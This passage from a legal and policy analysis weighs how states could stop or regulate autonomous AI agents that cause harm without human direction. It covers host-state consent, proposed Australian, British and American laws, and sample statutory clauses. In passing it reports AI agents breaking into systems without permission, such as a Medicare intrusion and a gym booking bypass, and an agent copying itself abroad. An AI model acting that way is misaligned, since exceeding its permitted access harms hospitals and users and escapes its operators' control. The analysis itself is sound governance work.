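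The host state could instead consent to a foreign agency's operation. If valid, that consent removes the problem under international law, as long as the agency stays within what the host agreed to. A hosting company cannot consent on behalf of its government. The Budapest Convention lets investigators obtain data stored abroad with the voluntary consent of someone entitled to disclose it, but that provision does not cover destroying a program.

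Even with the host's consent, the agency needs authority under domestic law. GCHQ has the easiest case if the disruption threatens national security. CSE could carry out a defensive operation if the minister has designated the hospitals' networks. ASD would have to argue that it was disrupting cybercrime, and evidence that the operator had merely forgotten the server would seriously weaken that argument. American forces would need authorisation from the President or the defence secretary.

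If the host refuses or stays silent, the victim's government should put the request in writing, with the evidence and a deadline that reflects the danger. That record helps show that the host knew. If the host could act but won't, the victim's government can consider countermeasures, provided it regards due diligence as binding. If the host is willing but lacks the skill, the victim's government can offer help and ask again for consent.

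Unilateral action would then rest on necessity. A lawyer could make a serious case for it if patients were in immediate danger, blocking the traffic had failed and the host could not respond in time, but should reject it if one hospital had lost its appointment system for an afternoon. The operation should affect only the agent, because the server may also support services people in the host country rely on. If the agent copies itself to a second country, the government must repeat the process there, though a very short deadline may be reasonable by then.

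The justification could also end while the operation is under way. If a developer tells officials that the agent is theirs and that they can stop it, unilateral action is no longer the only way to protect the hospitals, and officials should let the developer shut it down.

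## Amend the law: proposals, drafting choices and objections

An official who finds that no existing power fits can only recommend changing the law. Governments, legislators and researchers have proposed several changes since 2025. Nearly all would put duties on AI developers or let ministers stop a system, and hardly any would change what a security agency may investigate.

### Australia: new duties and perhaps a new offence

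The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review after the Medicare case became public. Under its *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September 2026, the review would assess whether Australia's laws and information-sharing arrangements were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident, and whether current offences and penalties were adequate. The department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. It did not list ASIO as a partner, which suggests that officials saw the intrusion as a cyber security and regulatory problem.

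On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but under several of them officials need only consider a measure. Recommendation 3, for example, is for the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. Other recommendations are more practical, such as making fewer government systems reachable from the internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans also have until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

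The government separately announced a regulator with power to impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny, six duties would require these companies to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, notify the government of incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. The first duty matters most here because the model in the Medicare case was still in development. Ministers plan to introduce the bill in 2027, though EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that they have not set a date.

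Recommendation 8 is for departments to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. Since 2024 a company has been liable when an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. That offence relies on somebody having committed the underlying crime, but an AI agent can't commit a crime, so Parliament would have to define "harmful conduct" without relying on the existing offences.

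Avinash Singh, an Australian criminal lawyer quoted in Taylor (2026), *Humans or robots?*, says no current offence covers AI that causes harm "without human intent or negligence". The new offence would fill only part of that gap, because it applies to companies that fail to take reasonable steps, which is negligence in the ordinary sense. If a developer took every reasonable step and its agent still caused harm, nobody would have committed a crime. That seems fair, but ministers shouldn't promise that the offence will cover every rogue agent. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June intrusion would have breached the proposed laws.

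Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports two academic reactions. Michael Duffy of Monash University expects it to be hard to prove fault and to work out which harms a company could have foreseen. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties will be much more useful. He compares the plan to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. Toby Walsh, who wanted OpenAI prosecuted, doubts that fines can work at all against companies this rich.

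The reporting duty and the offence could also undermine each other. A developer that promptly reports an intrusion may give prosecutors evidence against itself. To address this, Recommendation 4 suggests protections for disclosures, modelled on an existing rule that limits how agencies can use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. The drafters will have to decide whether a company that reports within hours deserves protection even if its safeguards were terrible.

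None of the recommendations the government has described would change the definition of "security" in the ASIO Act, so ASIO's mandate would stay as it is.

### Britain: powers to stop a system

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the government lacks the powers it would need in an AI crisis. According to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it proposed that a future AI bill should let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

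The think tank's complaint is partly overstated, since regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could already do much of this when a whole region is in danger. But the Act is of little use before the damage becomes that serious, which is when an order to a developer might help most. A year later, the government had still not legislated. In September 2026, Parliament's human rights committee called for new AI legislation (So, 2026, *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation*).

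Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a more drastic power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly described the test as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with Sobel on the text, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

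The amendment defined an AI system broadly enough to include a spam filter, so the emergency test would have been almost the only limit on the amendment's scope. Targeting a data centre could also affect more than the runaway agent, because the same centre may host patient records for the hospital the agent is attacking.

MPs debated the bill on 16 June 2026 and then gave it a third reading, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's clause appears not to have become part of the bill. However, Part 4 lets a minister give directions in the interests of national security, which might achieve some of what the clause intended. MPs voted 258 to 151 against making the government keep a register of hostile states for use with that power, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)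 Bill* records. Tying the power to a list of states could have made ministers slower to use it against an AI agent that no state sent, though the register's supporters had reason to worry about foreign states.

In September, Sobel introduced a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, according to UnHerd (2026). It would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems and create powers to monitor and control them. Bills from backbench MPs seldom become law without government support.

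### Canada and the United States: planning and incident reports

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, have worked on national security scenarios for advanced AI. Others have since called on the Canadian government to prepare for a loss of control over AI. Such planning can show officials where they lack authority, but it does not grant them that authority.

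A more useful Canadian proposal, though not about AI, came from the public inquiry into the 2022 convoy emergency. It recommended that Parliament stop using the CSIS definition of a threat in the Emergencies Act. If Parliament instead defined a public order emergency by the danger to the public, the cabinet would no longer have to decide whether a hospital network's failure was sabotage. Parliament had not made the change by the January 2026 appeal ruling.

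American legislators have made the most progress on incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare case would not qualify on that ground because nobody was hurt.

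The same statute defines catastrophic risk to include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This useful wording allowed the legislature to describe a machine's conduct using the criminal law without attributing a guilty mind to the machine. An Australian drafter could borrow the phrase to define "harmful conduct". A court would still have to decide how much of the hypothetical human's state of mind to assume, since taking something is theft only if the purpose is dishonest.

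New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar definitions and requires a report within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to addressing undirected harm. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if that behavior was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later replaced that wording to bring the statute closer to California's.

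US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of the most powerful systems submit them to a federal testing programme. Its very broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, so the gym case might qualify. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

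Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more detailed system. Before publicly releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is acceptably safe. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause, and help change the developer's safety procedures.

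Ortega's definition does not depend on intent. If a developer claims that its agents stay within the systems they have permission to use, an unauthorised break-in by one of them counts as an incident. But the developer writes the claims, and few events would count as incidents under a vague national security case, so the agency would have to insist on specific claims. The proposal also applies only once a company releases a model, so it would not have covered the experimental model in the Medicare case.

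| Proposal | What it would change | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: regulator and six duties | Developers' duties, with penalties | Announced; bill planned for 2027 |
| Australia: failure to prevent harm | Offences | Departments are exploring options |
| UK: emergency powers over AI companies | Response powers | Think tank proposal |
| UK: data centre shutdown clause | Response powers | Appears to have fallen in the Commons |
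| UK: Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | A ban, with monitoring powers | Introduced by a backbench MP |
| Canada: new definition in the Emergencies Act | Response powers | Recommended in 2023 |
| California: critical safety incidents | Reporting | In force |
| New York: RAISE Act | Reporting | In force from January 2027 |
| US: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Testing | Introduced in the Senate |
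| US: national security incident regime | Reporting, containment and investigation | Research proposal |

### Four ways to draft the change

A drafter who wants the law to cover undirected harm can add such harm to the list of threats, attribute the agent's conduct to a person, create a power triggered by the damage, or write a separate statute for AI incidents. The sample clauses below are short, and a real statute would need to define nearly all their terms.

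Adding a head to the threat list would change an agency's mandate:

> "Security" includes the protection of the people from serious harm that an AI system causes, whether or not any person directed or intended it.

The words "whether or not" mean that investigators need not prove that nobody gave an order. A clause limited to systems "outside human control" would require that proof, which is hardest to get in the first days after an incident. Australia's 2010 border security provision is a model for avoiding this requirement.

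Attribution leaves the existing offences alone and supplies the missing person:

> This Act treats an AI agent's act as the act of each person who developed or operated the agent, and treats that person as intending whatever the agent was trying to do.

Legislatures already use the first half of this technique. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision of the department's head, which makes the government answerable for its software. The second half of the clause is much harsher, because it could send someone to prison for an intention they never had.

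A power based on effect ignores both the agent's status and its operator's state of mind:

> A minister may order any person to stop a program running on that person's computers if the program is seriously disrupting an essential service, or is likely to do so, whether or not anyone is at fault.

This proposal would extend the approach of the emergency statutes to the company that hosts the agent. It uses the word "program" instead of "AI system" so that nobody has to argue about what counts as AI during an emergency such as a hospital outage.

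A separate incident statute would regulate developers and operators directly:

> (1) A person who develops or operates an AI agent must notify the regulator within 24 hours of learning that the agent has entered or altered another person's computer system without permission.
>
> (2) The regulator may order that person to stop the agent, preserve its records and inform anyone it affected.

### How the clauses perform

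A harmless fault is a useful test of the clauses, in addition to the three cases. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling tool puts 200 patients in the wrong consulting rooms after a software update. Staff notice within the hour, and no one misses treatment.

| Clause | Medicare case | Gym case | Untraced-operator case | Harmless fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head of security | Doubtful, because the harm was minor | Outside | Covered if the disruption is serious | Outside, but an agency might still take an interest |
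| Attribution | Makes OpenAI the intruder | Makes the customer an intruder too | Little use until someone finds an operator | Hospital answers for the tool, but probably no offence |
| Power based on effect | Outside | Outside | Covered if the server is in the country | Outside, unless it looks likely to become serious |
| Incident statute | Covered once OpenAI learns of it | Covered, which is absurd | Covered only if a developer or operator learns of it | Outside |

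#### Where the new head and the attribution clause go wrong

The new head would help most when the operator cannot be traced. ASIO or CSIS could start investigating suspected sabotage and continue after learning that the harm was accidental. But ASIO can gather intelligence "relevant to security" without suspecting anybody, so the new head could also let it collect intelligence on harmless faults. If a scheduling tool misplaced 200 patients without harming them, an eager official could call the fault relevant because the tool might misdirect ambulances next year.

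A legislature could close much of the gap with a narrower rule that lets an agency continue under an existing warrant for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, after it stops suspecting a hostile actor. During that period, the agency could use the warrant only to protect people from immediate danger and to hand the case to another body. This would let it keep monitoring the traffic during the worst days without making faulty software a permanent part of its remit.

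The attribution clause produces a bad result for the gym customer, who asked only for a class but would be treated in law as having intended to bypass a booking system. Limiting the clause to developers would protect the customer. But the company that made a freely downloadable model would then be legally responsible for whatever strangers did with it, and in the untraced-operator case it couldn't stop the agent anyway. The clause also wouldn't guarantee a conviction in the Medicare case, because a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI knew the access was unauthorised. If Parliament also deemed the company to have that knowledge, very little of the ordinary requirement of a guilty mind would remain.

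The "failure to prevent" offence is a better form of attribution because it makes a company liable for its own carelessness and gives a careful company a defence. As currently worded, it covers only the company that developed the model. Irregular, the outside firm whose misconfigured test led to an attack on a real website, was running OpenAI's models but had not developed them, so the offence would not cover it.

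#### Small words in the other two clauses

The important word in the effect-based power is "likely". If the clause said "could disrupt", a minister could use it against almost any bug in a hospital system. Members of the House of Lords have raised the same point about Britain's cyber bill. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists amendments that would limit an "incident" to an event likely to do harm, rather than one capable of it. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed a similar change to the definition of a data centre incident. These amendments would also exclude some near misses, which are often the least damaging warnings a regulator gets. It would make sense to use a broad definition for reports and a narrow one for orders.

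The incident statute fits the Medicare case best. It would have required OpenAI, which had documented the intrusion by 12 August, to notify the regulator about four weeks earlier than it did. It would not have helped during the first eight weeks, when the company apparently didn't know about the intrusion. A duty that starts when a company learns of an intrusion also gives companies a reason not to look, so the statute needs to require them to monitor their agents as well.

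The statute needs a threshold for cases like the gym customer's. Parliament could exempt consumers, or require reports only when an agent enters a government or essential system, takes credentials or causes at least a set amount of damage. A threshold based on injury, like California's, is too high because an agent can steal the passwords to a health system without hurting anyone.

The best package seems to be the incident statute plus a narrow, short-lived power to order hosting companies to stop a program. It would cover the Medicare case and the domestic version of the untraced-operator case. No clause helps much when the server is abroad, its host ignores requests and nobody knows who the operator is. In that situation, governments need agreements with other countries more than a better definition.

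### The Southport review

In July 2024 a 17-year-old, Axel Rudakubana, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to kill several other people. The police found no political, religious, racial or ideological cause behind the attack, so it was not terrorism in British law. Many people thought this strange, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he was willing to change the law. The government asked Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation, whether the definition should cover extreme violence without an ideology.

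In March 2025, Hall advised against removing the need for a cause from the definition of terrorism. The definition was already wide, and the change would have extended terrorism law to many people who are not terrorists in any ordinary sense. Special arrest powers also depend on the definition, as do the offences of encouraging terrorism and possessing documents useful to terrorists. Hall warned that people who shared violent war footage might be prosecuted for encouraging terrorism.

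Hall found a gap in the law on people who plan a massacre alone and for no cause. They may commit no serious offence before the attack begins, because conspiracy requires at least two people and attempted murder requires more than preparation. He recommended a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, said the government would close the gap.

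This is the best-argued precedent for leaving the threat lists alone. "Security" in the ASIO Act works much like "terrorism" in British law, as a single definition that makes powers of surveillance, compulsory questioning and secrecy available. A legislature that widens the definition to deal with one frightening incident widens all of those powers. Hall asked which power the authorities had lacked and proposed only that. In the Medicare case, the government lacked prompt notice and a clear power to make OpenAI preserve its logs, and it could obtain both without extending ASIO's mandate.

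The comparison is limited because the Southport attacker could be convicted of murder without terrorism law. After an undirected attack on a hospital, there may be no defendant and no offence under ordinary criminal law. Supporters of a new head could fairly reply that Hall might have answered differently if murder law had also failed. But that doesn't show that an intelligence service is the right body to fill the gap.

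### Other objections and the replies to them

A security statute that covered serious disruption from any software would also cover ordinary failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone treatment. Under such a statute, an intelligence agency could have investigated the company's staff, even though there was no attack and engineers fixed the problem largely in public. Limiting the clause to AI would not avoid this problem for long, because more and more ordinary software contains AI.

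Secrecy does harm even when officials behave well, because hospitals and developers learn from detailed accounts of what went wrong. Information Age reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason for withholding the full rapid review, although he also called the incident's direct implications minor. Some parts of such a report, such as details of an unpatched flaw, may deserve protection. A separate AI regulator could publish the rest more easily than an intelligence service could. Legislators could also require the regulator to release a summary after a fixed time.

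Wider security powers could also threaten the privacy of people who use AI systems, because finding one misbehaving agent among millions of accounts might mean scanning them all, including users' instructions and private documents. Supporters of wider powers can point out that officials would need a warrant, which would stop them from searching at will. But a judge has to apply the definition that Parliament wrote, so a broad definition leads to broad warrants. Ortega proposes examining the model directly, which is less intrusive because investigators can learn a great deal by testing it without reading customers' conversations.

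Another practical objection is that the agencies may not know enough about AI. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, evaluate models. Prins Ralson, who runs the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people to do this work were in the government's plan. Intelligence services could reply that they already have excellent cyber specialists, and MI5 has opened its own AI threat centre. But specialists who know how a foreign service hides in a network may not know why a model ignored its instructions. Both safety institutes and intelligence services would have to compete for new staff with the companies they investigate.

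Some campaigners already describe advanced AI as a hostile actor. An article in PoliticsHome argues that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right". That description may be reasonable for a system nobody can control, but applying it to the agents of 2026 would benefit developers. If the law treats the agent as the enemy, the company that ran it without safeguards starts to look like another victim. A legislature can reduce this risk by stating that a security investigation doesn't affect anyone's liability, and by making developers pay for the response when they failed to take reasonable steps.

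The usual reply to these worries is to add safeguards such as sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date. Their record is mixed. Congress repeatedly renewed the unused lone wolf amendment, then let it expire when the two chambers deadlocked. Neither outcome reflected much judgement about whether the power worked. A sunset clause is more useful if the government must publish, before that date, how often it used the power, against what kind of system, and with what result.

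Independent review is probably the strongest of the safeguards. Hall, who had access to the evidence, advised the UK government in his Southport report not to widen the definition of terrorism, although it had strong political reasons to do so. Canada's NSIRA and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor could do similar work on a new AI power. But reviewers need secure tenure. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with too few members to carry out its main functions.
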